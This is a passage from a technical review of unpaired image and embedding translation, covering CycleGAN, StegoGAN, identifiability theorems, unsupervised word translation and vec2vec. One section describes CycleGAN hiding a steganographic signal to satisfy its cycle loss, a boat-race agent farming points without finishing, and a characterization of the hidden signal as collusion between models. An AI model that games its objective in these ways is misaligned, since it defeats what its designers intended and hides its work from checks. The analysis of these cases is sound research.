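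2. It adds noise to this scan to destroy any hidden signal. To reconstruct the original, it uses the noisy scan together with the features it set aside.
3. When it translates a healthy source scan, it adds set-aside features from a target scan before the discriminator judges the result. The generator can therefore match the target collection without inventing tumours.

After training, the model translates source scans without the added features. A penalty discourages it from setting aside too much.

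In a test where the source scans were healthy and 60% of the target scans showed tumours, a tumour detector found false tumours in 4.2% of StegoGAN's translations and 22.7% of CycleGAN's. It wrongly marked 1.1 pixels per 10,000 as tumour for StegoGAN, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN. In another test, Wu and colleagues removed all motorways from the aerial photographs but left them in up to 65% of the maps. StegoGAN never drew false motorways, while every other method drew more as the share of maps with motorways rose.

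However, the test images contained no tumours or motorways either, so a model that could never draw them would have scored perfectly. The tests do not show whether StegoGAN would keep a real tumour when both collections contain tumours, as they did in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what has no counterpart is subjective, and that engineers must tune the penalty. Some versions of the model set aside rivers as well as place names.

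### Relaxing the match

If only the proportions differ, engineers can instead stop requiring an exact match. One way is *unbalanced* optimal transport, which still keeps the total distance between matched images low but lets the weight of each example change, and penalizes those changes. In the tumour example, it could give less weight to source scans with tumours and more to target scans with tumours until tumour scans made up the same share of both sets.

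*Unbalancedness in Neural Monge Maps Improves Unpaired Domain Translation* (Eyring, Klein et al., 2023) uses this relaxation to translate handwritten digits into letters of similar shape. Exact matching turned some 8s into B and others into O because the proportions of digits and letters did not match. The relaxed version turned 8s into B and 1s into I. *UOTIP* (2026) applies the same relaxation to reconstructing images from degraded measurements.

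*Light Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) found that loosening the match for the face photographs preserved people's sex more often, but fewer of the translated adults looked young. The method also assumes that images that belong together are close under the chosen distance. It cannot distinguish a difference in proportions that is an accident of data collection from one that is part of the true relation.

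Newer generators still have this problem. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, translated daytime driving photographs into night ones and used the translated photographs to train an object detector. Night photographs contain many bright lights, so generators tend to add headlights and traffic signals that were not in the original. The detector scored 8.3 for traffic lights at night when trained on daytime photographs alone. Adding translated photographs from any of ten earlier methods, including several diffusion models, lowered the score to between 3.5 and 6.5.

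Li and colleagues used labelled boxes around the objects in the training photographs to penalise their generator for producing anything that looked like a labelled object outside the boxes. This raised the score for traffic lights to 8.6, barely above the detector that had used no translations, compared with 11.9 for training on real night photographs. Across all object types, the score rose much more, from 13.8 to 17.4, close to the 17.9 for real night photographs.

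### Is this a case of misalignment?

In *Steganography and the CycleGAN*, a short 2022 talk, Jan Czechowski argues that the hidden signal is a simple, well-documented model of misalignment, in which an AI system does something its designers did not want while pursuing the goal they gave it. According to Czechowski, the designers asked for something impossible, since nobody can reconstruct a roof from a map that leaves it out, and training produced a workaround. Czechowski suggests looking for other training tasks that are impossible without cheating, and for general ways to change them.

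The case does have the structure of a misspecified goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, lists it among exploited score functions. In another of its examples, an agent meant to win a boat race was trained to maximise the game's score. It circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In both cases the designers used a measurable score in place of what they wanted, and the function with the best score was not the one they intended.

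But CycleGAN lacks much of what makes misalignment worrying in more capable systems. It does not plan or act over time, and it has no information about the people who use it. Dharna and colleagues describe the hidden signal as collusion between models, but the two generators have no separate interests, because training adjusts both to reduce the same cycle term. The signal is invisible to people only because the adversarial term penalises what the discriminator detects. Czechowski reports an audience suggestion that the discriminator's design may explain why it missed fine patterns that people also miss. The signal also does not change when someone looks for it, so a simple test with noise or JPEG compression exposes it. The case therefore provides evidence about badly chosen objectives, but little about deliberate deception.

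Czechowski's diagnosis also doesn't cover every instance of the hidden signal. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between images of two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, with the same background and lighting. Each image of one actor had a single counterpart, so a correct translation could in principle have been reversed perfectly. But the reconstructions were highly sensitive to faint noise, a problem that checking whether the task was possible would not have revealed. Adding noise during training reduced this sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 on their measure, and the squared error of the translations fell from 32.5 to 22.2.

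## What rules out the wrong translations?

Cycle consistency leaves every measure-preserving automorphism (MPA) in the solution set. The identity term excludes them only by favouring small changes, and that preference may be wrong. Making the intended mapping the only solution requires more information. Theorists have mainly studied two kinds: labels for all the examples, and a few correct pairs combined with an assumption about the form of the mapping.

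### Matching labelled groups

Suppose half of the essays come from first-year students and half from final-year students, and each examiner's marks are listed with the student's year. The first examiner's marks are still uniform on [0,1] overall, but first-year marks have density 2(1 − x) and final-year marks have density 2x, so three quarters of the final-year marks are above 0.5. If the correct conversion is 10x, three quarters of the second examiner's final-year marks are above 5. The wrong conversion, 10 − 10x, would put three quarters of them below 5, so comparing the two examiners' final-year marks rules it out without matching individual essays.

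In 2024, Shrestha and Fu turned this idea into a method called *diversified distribution matching*. It trains one mapping for the whole collection but gives each labelled group its own discriminator, so the mapping has to match every group's distribution separately. The labels must describe something that the translation should not change, such as hair colour when the task is to turn photos of faces into cartoons. The method requires these labels only during training.

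Their illustration uses two Gaussians with variance 1 and different means. If the means are 0 and 3, the reflection x → −x preserves the first group but moves the mean of the second from 3 to −3. The reflection x → 6 − x preserves the second group but moves the mean of the first from 0 to 6. Each group has only one smooth MPA besides the identity, and the two are different, so no wrong smooth mapping preserves both groups.

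Separate matching also helps when the proportions differ, as in the brain scan example. With labels, the translation can match scans with tumours to other scans with tumours, whatever their share of each collection, so it no longer has to remove tumours.

### How different must the groups be?

The theorem requires the groups to be *sufficiently diverse*. For any two separate regions A and B, each open and connected, A and B must have different probabilities in at least one group. That group can differ between pairs of regions.

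Suppose a continuous, invertible map moves some point. It then carries a small enough region around that point to a separate region. If the map also preserves every group's distribution, the two regions have the same probability in every group, which contradicts the condition. The identity is therefore the only continuous, invertible map that preserves every group's distribution.

The condition is much harder to meet in more than one dimension. If the two Gaussians are round and lie in a plane, reflection across the line through their means preserves both. In three dimensions, every rotation about that line also preserves both.

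The same is true of any two smooth, positive densities in three dimensions, Gaussian or not. Points where the two densities have the same ratio generally form a surface, and we can move the points within each surface in a way that preserves the first density. The second density is the first multiplied by the ratio, which stays constant as a point moves within its surface, so the movement preserves the second density too. The same argument works whenever the data have more dimensions than there are groups. Labels for ten digits therefore cannot rule out every wrong mapping between images that vary in more than ten ways.

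Shrestha and Fu also prove a version for groups that are not quite diverse enough. If the condition fails only for regions up to r across, the error of the learned mapping is at most 2rL, where L is the largest factor by which the intended mapping can stretch a distance. This bound is useful only if r is small. For the two round Gaussians, any line or plane through both means cuts the space into two halves, each with the same probability in both groups, so r is infinite.

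### The probability bound

The theorem itself is a statement about probability. Let ρ be an upper limit on the probability that a given pair of groups fails the diversity condition. With I groups, there are I(I − 1)/2 pairs, and the theorem gives the probability of identifying the intended mapping as at least

1 − ρ^(I(I − 1)/2).

Ten groups make 45 pairs. Even if each pair fails with probability 0.9, the chance that all 45 fail is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.009, so by the theorem, the probability of success is above 99%.

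This calculation multiplies the 45 probabilities, which is valid only if the pairs fail independently. But the 45 pairs are made from only ten distributions, each of which appears in nine pairs. If the ten distributions were independent random draws, only pairs with no distribution in common would be sure to fail independently, and ten distributions make at most five such pairs. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which lowers the guarantee from 99% to 41%.

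Real groups may not be independent, because one symmetry can affect all of them. If mirror images were equally common in every group, all 45 pairs would fail together, and adding more groups of the same kind would not help. By the stirring argument, every pair of smooth, positive densities fails in three or more dimensions, so ρ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Labels nevertheless helped a lot in practice. With digit labels, the perceived distance from the correct image was 0.11 on the rotated digits, compared with 0.34 for CycleGAN without the identity term. With four types of footwear as labels, it was 0.29 on the rotated shoes, compared with 0.43 for CycleGAN. ZeroDIM, an earlier method that used the same four labels differently, scored 0.38.

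The labels did not all have to be accurate. Giving random labels to 40% of the digit images left the distance at 0.10, but giving them to 60% raised it to 0.25. Ten labels cannot determine the mapping by themselves, so the networks' bias toward some mappings over others probably helped determine it.

### Flows that keep the groups apart

In 2025, Shrestha and Fu adapted the method to flow matching, which avoids adversarial training. Adversarial training is often unstable and gives no path from the source to the target. Some applications, such as studying how cells develop, need that path.

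Flow matching usually draws a straight line between each randomly paired source and target sample. The network then learns the average velocity of the lines that pass through each point at each moment. Labels make it possible to pair samples only within the same group, but this fails when lines from different groups cross.

Suppose group 1 has to travel from around (1, 1) to around (−1, −1), and group 2 from around (1, −1) to around (−1, 1). Halfway through, both pass near (0, 0), where group 1 should be moving down and group 2 up. The network can give only one velocity at that point, so it gives the average, which has no vertical component. Neither group crosses the horizontal axis, so each arrives at the other's destination.

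*Diversified flow matching* replaces the straight lines with curved paths that a second network learns. The inner level of training finds the best velocities for each group's paths, and the outer level adjusts the paths until the velocity at every point is the same for all groups. Shrestha and Fu prove that this keeps the original method's guarantee if some smooth flow produces the intended mapping.

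Training on two levels takes a lot of computation. A version that needs less first learns paths that keep the groups apart, then trains a single velocity network on those paths. In a test with two clusters in a plane, the clusters avoided a collision by travelling at different speeds. The average translation error was 2.4, compared with about 10 for straight lines.

The version that uses fewer resources assumes that the groups do not overlap, which conflicts with the diversity condition. Suppose the labels are "male" and "female", and no face could belong to both groups. Reshuffling the men's faces while preserving their distribution would not affect the women's faces, so the labels cannot determine which cartoon each man's face should become.

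Shrestha and Fu used these two labels to translate photos of faces into cartoons. The perceptual distance between the photos and their cartoons was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for ordinary flow matching. But straight paths with the same labels gave a distance of 0.60, so nearly all of the improvement came from the labels, not the curved paths.

### One anchor pair and a sparse mapping

Shrestha and colleagues replaced the labels with a single anchor pair. Since anchor pairs alone cannot rule out stirring, they also assumed that the mapping is structurally sparse, as Zheng and colleagues did for nonlinear ICA. This means that for every input, some group of outputs must have only that input in common.

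Like ICA, translation involves an unknown invertible function between inputs and outputs. In ICA the inputs are hidden, so their order and scale remain unknown. In translation, engineers have a collection of inputs that they can use to remove these remaining ambiguities.

The method considers all invertible mappings that match the target distribution and fit the anchor pair. Among these, it chooses one whose Jacobian, or table of derivatives, has the fewest nonzero entries on average. The proof that this gives the intended mapping has three steps:

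1. Sparsity leaves only simple changes. By the theorem of Zheng and colleagues, the chosen mapping can differ from the intended one only by reordering the inputs and applying an invertible function to each.
2. Distribution matching leaves finitely many of these. Each function must turn the distribution of one input into that of another, which leaves one increasing and one decreasing candidate at most, as with the examiners' marks. With D inputs, there are D! orderings and at most 2ᴰ choices of functions for each.
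3. A random anchor pair excludes all the others with probability one. Reversing an input leaves only its median in place, and a reordering fits the anchor only if one input happens to be an exact function of another. Each such coincidence has probability zero, and so does any finite number of them together.

In the example of essays with two marks, suppose the marks for style and argument are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the correct conversion multiplies both by ten. Stirring would make each converted mark depend on both original marks, so sparsity excludes it. The remaining 2! × 2² = 8 conversions, including the correct one, differ only in whether they swap the marks and which marks they reverse.

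An anchor pair identifies the correct conversion if, for example, the essay has marks of 0.2 and 0.7 from the first examiner and 2 and 7 from the second, because the seven wrong conversions would give (8, 7), (2, 3), (8, 3), (7, 2), (3, 2), (7, 8) and (3, 8). An essay with marks of 0.3 and 0.7 from the first examiner would not be enough, because swapping the marks and reversing both also gives (3, 7). Such essays all lie on four lines in the square, so a randomly chosen essay has probability zero of being one of them.

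With ten inputs there are up to 3.7 billion candidates, and a single exact pair still excludes all but one. Small errors make this less reliable. Suppose they hide a reversal whenever a pixel's value is in the middle 1% of its distribution. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 1,024 inputs, one anchor pair would then leave about ten pixels undetermined on average, and two independent pairs would leave about 0.1. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover noisy anchor pairs or limited data. The theorem also keeps ICA's requirement that effects in the learned mapping do not cancel out.

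### Tests on digits and shoes

For images of this size, the Jacobian has over a million entries, too many to calculate at every training step. The method instead makes small random changes to about a tenth of the input pixels and penalises the total change in the output. A mapping in which each input pixel affects few output pixels has a low penalty.

In a test with two-dimensional data, a model trained without an anchor pair matched the target distribution but had a translation error of 0.83. Adding one anchor pair reduced the error to 0.17.

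Shrestha and colleagues then returned to the rotated digits and shoes. The table gives the pixel error for the digits and the perceptual distance for the shoes. StarGAN-v2 is a newer method for unpaired translation.

| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | None | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| StarGAN-v2 | None | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Diversified distribution matching | A label for every image | 0.35 | 0.29 |
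| Anchor pairs with sparsity | 1 pair (digits), 10 pairs (shoes) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

CycleGAN's score on the shoes is for the version with the identity term.

The digit experiment supports the claim that the method needs both the sparsity penalty and the anchor pair. With the same network in each case, distribution matching alone had an error of 0.50. Adding only the sparsity penalty raised the error to 0.63, and adding only the anchor pair raised it to 0.65. Adding both lowered it to 0.20.

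The comparison with labels is less convincing. Rotation suits the sparsity assumption perfectly, because each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel, and the error of 0.20 comes from one randomly chosen anchor pair. When Shrestha and colleagues tried five different pairs, with 20,000 training steps instead of 50,000, the average error was 0.37, about the same as with labels.

For the shoes, the distance was 0.40 with one anchor pair, 0.39 with two and 0.38 with five, no real improvement on what StarGAN-v2 achieved with none. It fell to 0.32 with ten. Shrestha and colleagues blame approximate sparsity and imperfect training, but the task also departs from the theorem because an outline does not determine a shoe's colour and so has no single correct translation.

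Another test of the method used cells, where anchor pairs are scarce because measuring a cell usually destroys it. The task was to use a measurement of a cell's gene activity to predict which parts of its DNA are accessible. One anchor pair improved results meaningfully only when combined with the sparsity penalty.

### What each kind of information costs

Each digit collection had 60,000 training images, so the label-based method used 120,000 labels, while the other method used one pair. But labels can be easy to get, since many collections already include them and other models can often produce them. Shrestha and Fu used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to label the hair colour of cartoon faces. The label-based method can also work with many wrong labels if the collection is large, as the test with random labels showed.

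To make a pair, someone must know the correct output for a particular input. This is easy for rotated digits, but nobody can photograph the zebra that corresponds to a given horse. If engineers have only one pair, no other pairs can offset an error in it.

Shrestha and Fu point out that if every example has its own label, each group contains one input and one output, and their method becomes ordinary training on matched pairs. Finer labels therefore take more work to produce but allow fewer possible translations within each group.

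The sparsity assumption requires no extra data, but unpaired data cannot confirm it. A few spare pairs could at least reveal a wrong translation. Shrestha and colleagues expect the assumption to suit tasks such as rotating, sharpening or removing noise from images, where each output pixel depends on a small part of the input. It would suit lighting changes less well, because a pixel's shade can depend on objects elsewhere in the scene. The researchers suggest that other conditions from ICA, such as perpendicular influences, could replace sparsity in the first step of the proof, but they have not tested this.

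### Shared content and separate styles

All these methods assume that each input has exactly one correct translation, but often there are many. If the task is to turn a cat into a dog in the same pose, a dog of any breed is correct.

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) models each image as g(c, s), with *content* c, such as the pose, and *style* s, such as the breed. The content has the same distribution in every domain, but the style does not. To translate a cat image into a dog image, the model extracts the cat's content and combines it with a style from the dog domain.

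Training fits an invertible encoder that splits each image into a content code and a style code. The content code must have the same distribution in every domain and be independent of the style code. Under the theorem's conditions, each code is then an invertible function of the true content or style. This is sufficient for translation because every domain shares the same encoder. Two domains can be enough. Earlier results for nonlinear mixtures required 2d + 1 domains for d style variables and assumed that all the variables were independent.

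Engineers also don't need to know how many content and style variables there are. They can provide more than enough of both and penalise the number of style variables in use. Without this penalty, the style code could hold all the information and the content code could be constant. A constant has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of everything, so it would meet both requirements.

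The weak point is the condition that every set of content and style values, unless it depends on content alone, must have different probabilities in at least two domains. Continuous styles cannot meet this condition as stated, because some set of styles always has a probability of exactly one half in every domain.

Suppose, for example, that the content is two independent standard Gaussians and the encoder rotates them by an angle equal to the style. The rotated content is still two independent standard Gaussians for every style, so the content code has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the style, as training requires. But when the model combines this code with a new style, it undoes the rotation by the wrong angle, and the translated image has the wrong content. Adding domains does not help, because the example works for any distribution of styles.

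Shrestha and Fu tested the method on photos of cats, dogs and wild animals. Its translations were more varied and more realistic than StarGAN-v2's, scoring 13.7 against 16.8 on a measure of realism where lower is better. On photos of celebrities, StarGAN-v2 was more realistic, scoring 13.7 against the method's 16.6. The example images mostly preserve the animals' poses, but these photos have no correct translations to compare with, so the scores don't measure whether the content is right. Shrestha and Fu limit their claims to domains with the same kind of continuous data, which excludes text and translation between images and sound.

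## Why does unpaired translation often work anyway?

CycleGAN usually turns a horse into a zebra in the same pose, even though it trains without labels or anchor pairs and its loss also allows mirrored and scrambled translations. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The intended mapping may be simpler than the wrong ones, the data may be too irregular to have many symmetries, or the two collections may have nearly the same shape.

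### The simplest mapping that fits

DiscoGAN, a method similar to CycleGAN, learned to turn pictures of handbags into pictures of shoes in a similar style. It could instead have turned every striped bag into a checked shoe and every checked bag into a striped one, since the return translation could undo the exchange. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) suggest that such exchanges make a mapping more complex. They hypothesize that the intended mapping is approximately the least complex one that matches the target distribution. If they are right, unpaired translation works because engineers choose networks that are large enough to match the distribution but too small to learn a more complex mapping.

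They measure complexity by depth. Consider functions of the form

f = Wₙ₊₁ ∘ σ ∘ Wₙ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ W₁,

where each W is an invertible linear map and σ is the "leaky ReLU", which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. The complexity of f is the smallest n for which it can be written this way.

Limiting what the network can compute can rule out solutions. For example, suppose the source consists of points (x, 0.5) and the target of points (x, 2), with x uniform on [0,1] in both. Infinitely many mappings match the distributions, including those that cut the segment into pieces and rearrange them. Now suppose the network can only multiply a point by a 2 × 2 matrix, add a constant to each coordinate and then apply the leaky ReLU. The target has no negative coordinates, so the leaky ReLU changes nothing, and each output coordinate must be a straight-line function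 of x. The second coordinate must always equal 2. The first must be uniform on [0,1], so its slope is 1 or −1. The only remaining mappings send (x, 0.5) to (x, 2) or to (1 − x, 2).

These correspond to the two ways of converting the examiners' marks. They are equally simple, so simplicity cannot rule out a reflection. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge this and note that DiscoGAN sometimes turned cars to face the opposite way.

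For the general case, Galanti and colleagues relate the number of simplest mappings to the number of simple measure-preserving automorphisms (MPAs). Any two invertible mappings that match the target differ by an MPA of the source. If both mappings have n layers, this MPA has at most 2n, because the inverse of a leaky ReLU network needs no extra layers. So if the source has few MPAs with at most 2n layers, there are few simplest mappings. The full theorem allows approximate matches, but it assumes that a function determines the weights of its smallest network, apart from harmless changes. For leaky ReLU networks, they prove this assumption only when there is one hidden layer.

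### Changing the depth of the network

The hypothesis led them to make three predictions:

1. If the network is small enough, the adversarial loss in the target domain is sufficient, without cycle consistency.
2. The depth has to be right. A network that is too shallow cannot match the target, and one that is too deep may learn a wrong mapping. With matched pairs, extra layers do much less harm.
3. Real collections have few MPAs of low complexity.

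They tested the first prediction by training DiscoGAN's generator with only the adversarial loss. The generator changed the hair colour or sex of people in photos, or removed their glasses, and its output stayed closely related to the input. It also translated between shoes and their outlines, but it failed to produce meaningful translations between handbags and shoes.

To test the second prediction, they varied the number of layers. In the table, "mismatch" measures how well a discriminator can tell the outputs from real target images, and "similarity" measures how closely a face-recognition network's descriptions of the input and output agree.

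| Layers | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond to black hair, mismatch | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Blond to black hair, similarity | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Removing glasses, mismatch | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Removing glasses, similarity | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Between 8 and 10 layers, the mismatch barely changed but the similarity fell by more than half. The deeper networks still produced convincing faces, but those faces resembled their inputs much less, as the hypothesis predicts. The decline from 4 to 8 layers is weaker evidence, because a network that hardly changes a face also gets a high similarity score.

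To test the third prediction, Galanti and colleagues trained networks to map a collection to itself, with a reward for changing the images. Shallow networks learned the identity anyway. Deeper ones changed the background colour, and still deeper ones found other mappings, but translating back did not restore the original images, so the researchers concluded that these were probably not MPAs. In an experiment by Moriakov and colleagues, however, CycleGAN permuted handwritten digits, which shows that a network can find something close to an MPA without being rewarded for it. Ten equally common digits have obvious symmetries that faces lack, so whether the third prediction holds depends on the data.

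### Is depth the right measure?

Depth is a crude measure of complexity. It doesn't account for layer width or weight size, although Galanti and colleagues found that weight size did not reveal the best depth either. It is also a poor measure for networks with skip connections, which can leave most of an image unchanged however many layers they have. Partly for this reason, the researchers did not test CycleGAN, so their results do not directly explain its success.

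The hypothesis also seems to imply that larger networks should fail. To avoid this, Galanti and colleagues first trained a six-layer network, then trained a deeper one to match the target while staying close to the first network's outputs. When a 12-layer network turned black hair blond, this method raised the similarity from 0.09 to 0.18, but the mismatch also rose, from 0.08 to 0.17. With 8 layers, the similarity rose from 0.24 to 0.29 and the mismatch hardly changed. A large network can therefore keep some of the correspondence if something other than its size favours a simple mapping.

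### Irregular data

Uneven letter frequencies can be enough to break a substitution cipher. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to facts about the world. It examines whether people could translate the communication of animals such as sperm whales without examples of correct translations.

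Matching distributions would be a poor objective for translating whale communication into English, because English text covers topics, such as smartphones, that whales do not discuss. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate how plausible each translation is as English. For example, GPT-3 gave a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence about its father. Their method chooses, from a family of possible translators, the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

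Their first model of language consists of facts about pairs of things, such as which animals eat which. Their example has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (small crustaceans). The three Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd eog bennog*. Suppose we already know that *bwytaodd* means "eat" and comes first. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals with different English ones, but only one turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. *Siarc* must be the shark, since only sharks eat their own kind in the English list, so *eog* is salmon and *bennog* is herring.

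If the first Welsh sentence were missing, two translations would fit. The three animals could be shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysid. Each additional fact gives a wrong translator another chance to produce something implausible.

In the general model, the facts are random. Let n be the number of things that English can name, r the number that the source language can name, d the average number of facts about each thing, and m the number of source sentences. The parameter α measures how far the two languages agree on the facts, from 0 for no relation to 1 for full agreement. With probability at least 99%, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

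log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

More sentences shrink the second term, but the first remains even with unlimited data. The first term bounds the ambiguity that remains when the facts themselves allow several translations. If α is halved, d must quadruple to keep this term the same. This is the basis for Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that people can translate a more complex language with less common ground. In simulations with up to nine source animals and ten target animals, translation also became more accurate as the number of source animals grew.

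### Ruling out translators by their nonsense

Their second model assumes only that a random fraction α of possible texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", is nonsense in both languages. It doesn't assume any grammar or structure. A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible text into nonsense, which rules it out.

Suppose a translator gets 1% of texts wrong and a tenth of all texts are nonsense. Among 20,000 source texts it makes 200 errors, and the probability that none of them is nonsense is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Even if there are a million such translators, the expected number that survive is only 0.0007. In general, the error of the chosen translator is at most about

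ln |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| is the number of texts in the source language.

This argument works only if the number of possible translators is limited. If they included every way of reshuffling the texts, ln |Θ| would exceed |T| for any sizeable language and the bound would guarantee nothing. Irregular data therefore explain success only together with a limit on complexity. The same is true of images, since any continuous distribution has MPAs, however irregular it is. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the limit is realistic for language because a language model needs to know facts that a translator does not, such as that calves nurse from their mothers. They compare a translation model with 5 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

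Neither model is presented as a realistic picture of language. Random facts have few symmetries, but real facts may have more. For example, swapping "left" and "right" throughout a collection of stories would leave most of them plausible.

The theory also assumes that someone can find the best translator, which may be very hard. Practical systems often use back-translation, which resembles cycle consistency. The model translates a text and then learns to recover the original from its translation. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) reports that back-translation often fails when the model starts with little ability to translate. Earlier successes typically began with models that had learned some translation in pretraining, so their starting point may have helped select the right solution.

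### Dictionaries without translations

The third explanation is that both collections have nearly the same geometry. Researchers first used this idea to translate individual words. A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that embeddings of different languages have similar structures. They used 5,000 known translations to learn a linear map from one language's vectors to another's, and found that more complicated networks did no better.

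Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, removed the need for known translations. Their method works as follows:

1. A discriminator learns to tell mapped English vectors from, say, Italian ones. The map, which training keeps close to a rotation, learns to prevent this.
2. The method takes frequent words from the two languages that are each other's nearest neighbours after mapping, and treats them as anchor pairs.
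3. It calculates the rotation that best fits these pairs.

If the word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, every rotation would match equally well. The vectors of real vocabularies form uneven clusters, so far fewer rotations fit. From English to Italian, the method found the right translation for 66.2% of test words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used known translations.

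*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the method on more languages and compared it with a version that started from words spelled the same in both languages. It also built a network for each language by linking each word to its nearest neighbours, and measured how much the networks differed.

| English to | Correct with no pairs (%) | Correct with identical spellings (%) | Difference between networks |
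|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

Unpaired translation was least accurate for the languages whose networks differed most from English's, which fits the geometric explanation. Training on 1.7 billion words of Finnish did not help, so a lack of data was not the cause of the low accuracy.

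But differences in geometry only partly explain the near-zero scores. For Greek, Estonian and Finnish, about one run in ten did roughly as well as Turkish, so a useful rotation existed, but training usually missed it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a later method can align even English and Finnish by directly comparing the pattern of similarities within each language, without a discriminator.

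### Translating between text-embedding models

Newer embedding models represent a whole passage as one vector. Two models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors, so we can't compare them directly. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *vec2vec*, a method for translating between such models without any pairs. It builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, which is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which the shared structure is enough to learn a translation.

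In vec2vec, a separate input network for each model converts its vectors into a common code. A shared network processes the code, and separate output networks convert it back into either model's vectors. Training combines several losses:

- Discriminators compare the distributions of the translated vectors and of the common codes.
- A reconstruction loss and a cycle-consistency loss penalise vectors that do not return to their original values.
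- A geometric loss penalises changes in the dot products between pairs of vectors.

Vec2vec differs from CycleGAN mainly in its geometric loss. Only rotations and reflections preserve every dot product, so stirring and most other MPAs would have a higher loss.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one. Three of their five ordinary text models came from the same base model, BERT, and their vectors were so similar that matching them without translation was at least 99% accurate. The other 14 combinations of text models are a better test, because accuracy on them was about zero without translation. With vec2vec, it was between 82% and 100%.

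The same 14 translators were much less accurate on unfamiliar data. Their accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 60%, still far better than chance. Translators to or from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, were between 0% and 72% accurate on ordinary passages. But even imperfect translations can leak private information. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails using only the translated vectors.

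Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy in the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. The main results come from the best of several runs, and someone without any pairs would need another way to recognise a good run.

### A linear map is enough

Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaced the networks with a linear map and removed the discriminators. The method groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters between models by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others from the same model. It repeats this 30 times and uses the matched clusters as landmarks. It then treats passages with similar positions relative to the landmarks as approximate anchor pairs, fits a rotation to those pairs, and refines the rotation repeatedly.

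On the same five text models, Dar's method was 96% to 100% accurate. It used 60,000 passages instead of 2 million and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. It still failed occasionally on one pair of models, but even then its accuracy was about 90%. The result suggests that the intended mapping is close to a rotation and that much of vec2vec's difficulty came from its training. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), a trained translator between two kinds of data also came close to a rotation, though not to the best one.

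### How much geometry do models share?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found less similarity between models than the hypothesis suggests. It reports that wide and deep models can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons. After correcting for this, it found little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges, but the same items were still close neighbours in different models.

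*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The paper compares the shortest possible networks of links that join all the items in each representation, and finds that more capable models also share more of these links. Agreement on the actual distances is much weaker.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, compared distances in two text-embedding models. The correlation was above 0.8 for short distances and close to zero for long ones. They calculated each correlation within a band of similar distances, which tends to lower it, so the near-zero figure may understate how closely the long distances are related.

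They also explain why short distances might agree if both models learned contrastively. Let the matrix G describe how much an encoder stretches small distances in each direction. If the two versions of a text in a positive pair differ equally in all directions, the encoder approximately minimises

c · tr(G) − (λ/2) log det G,

where c depends on how different the versions are and λ is the weight on spreading texts out. The minimum is G = (λ/2c) I, where I is the identity matrix, so the encoder stretches all directions equally. Two such encoders therefore agree on short distances up to a scale factor. The argument does not apply to long distances.

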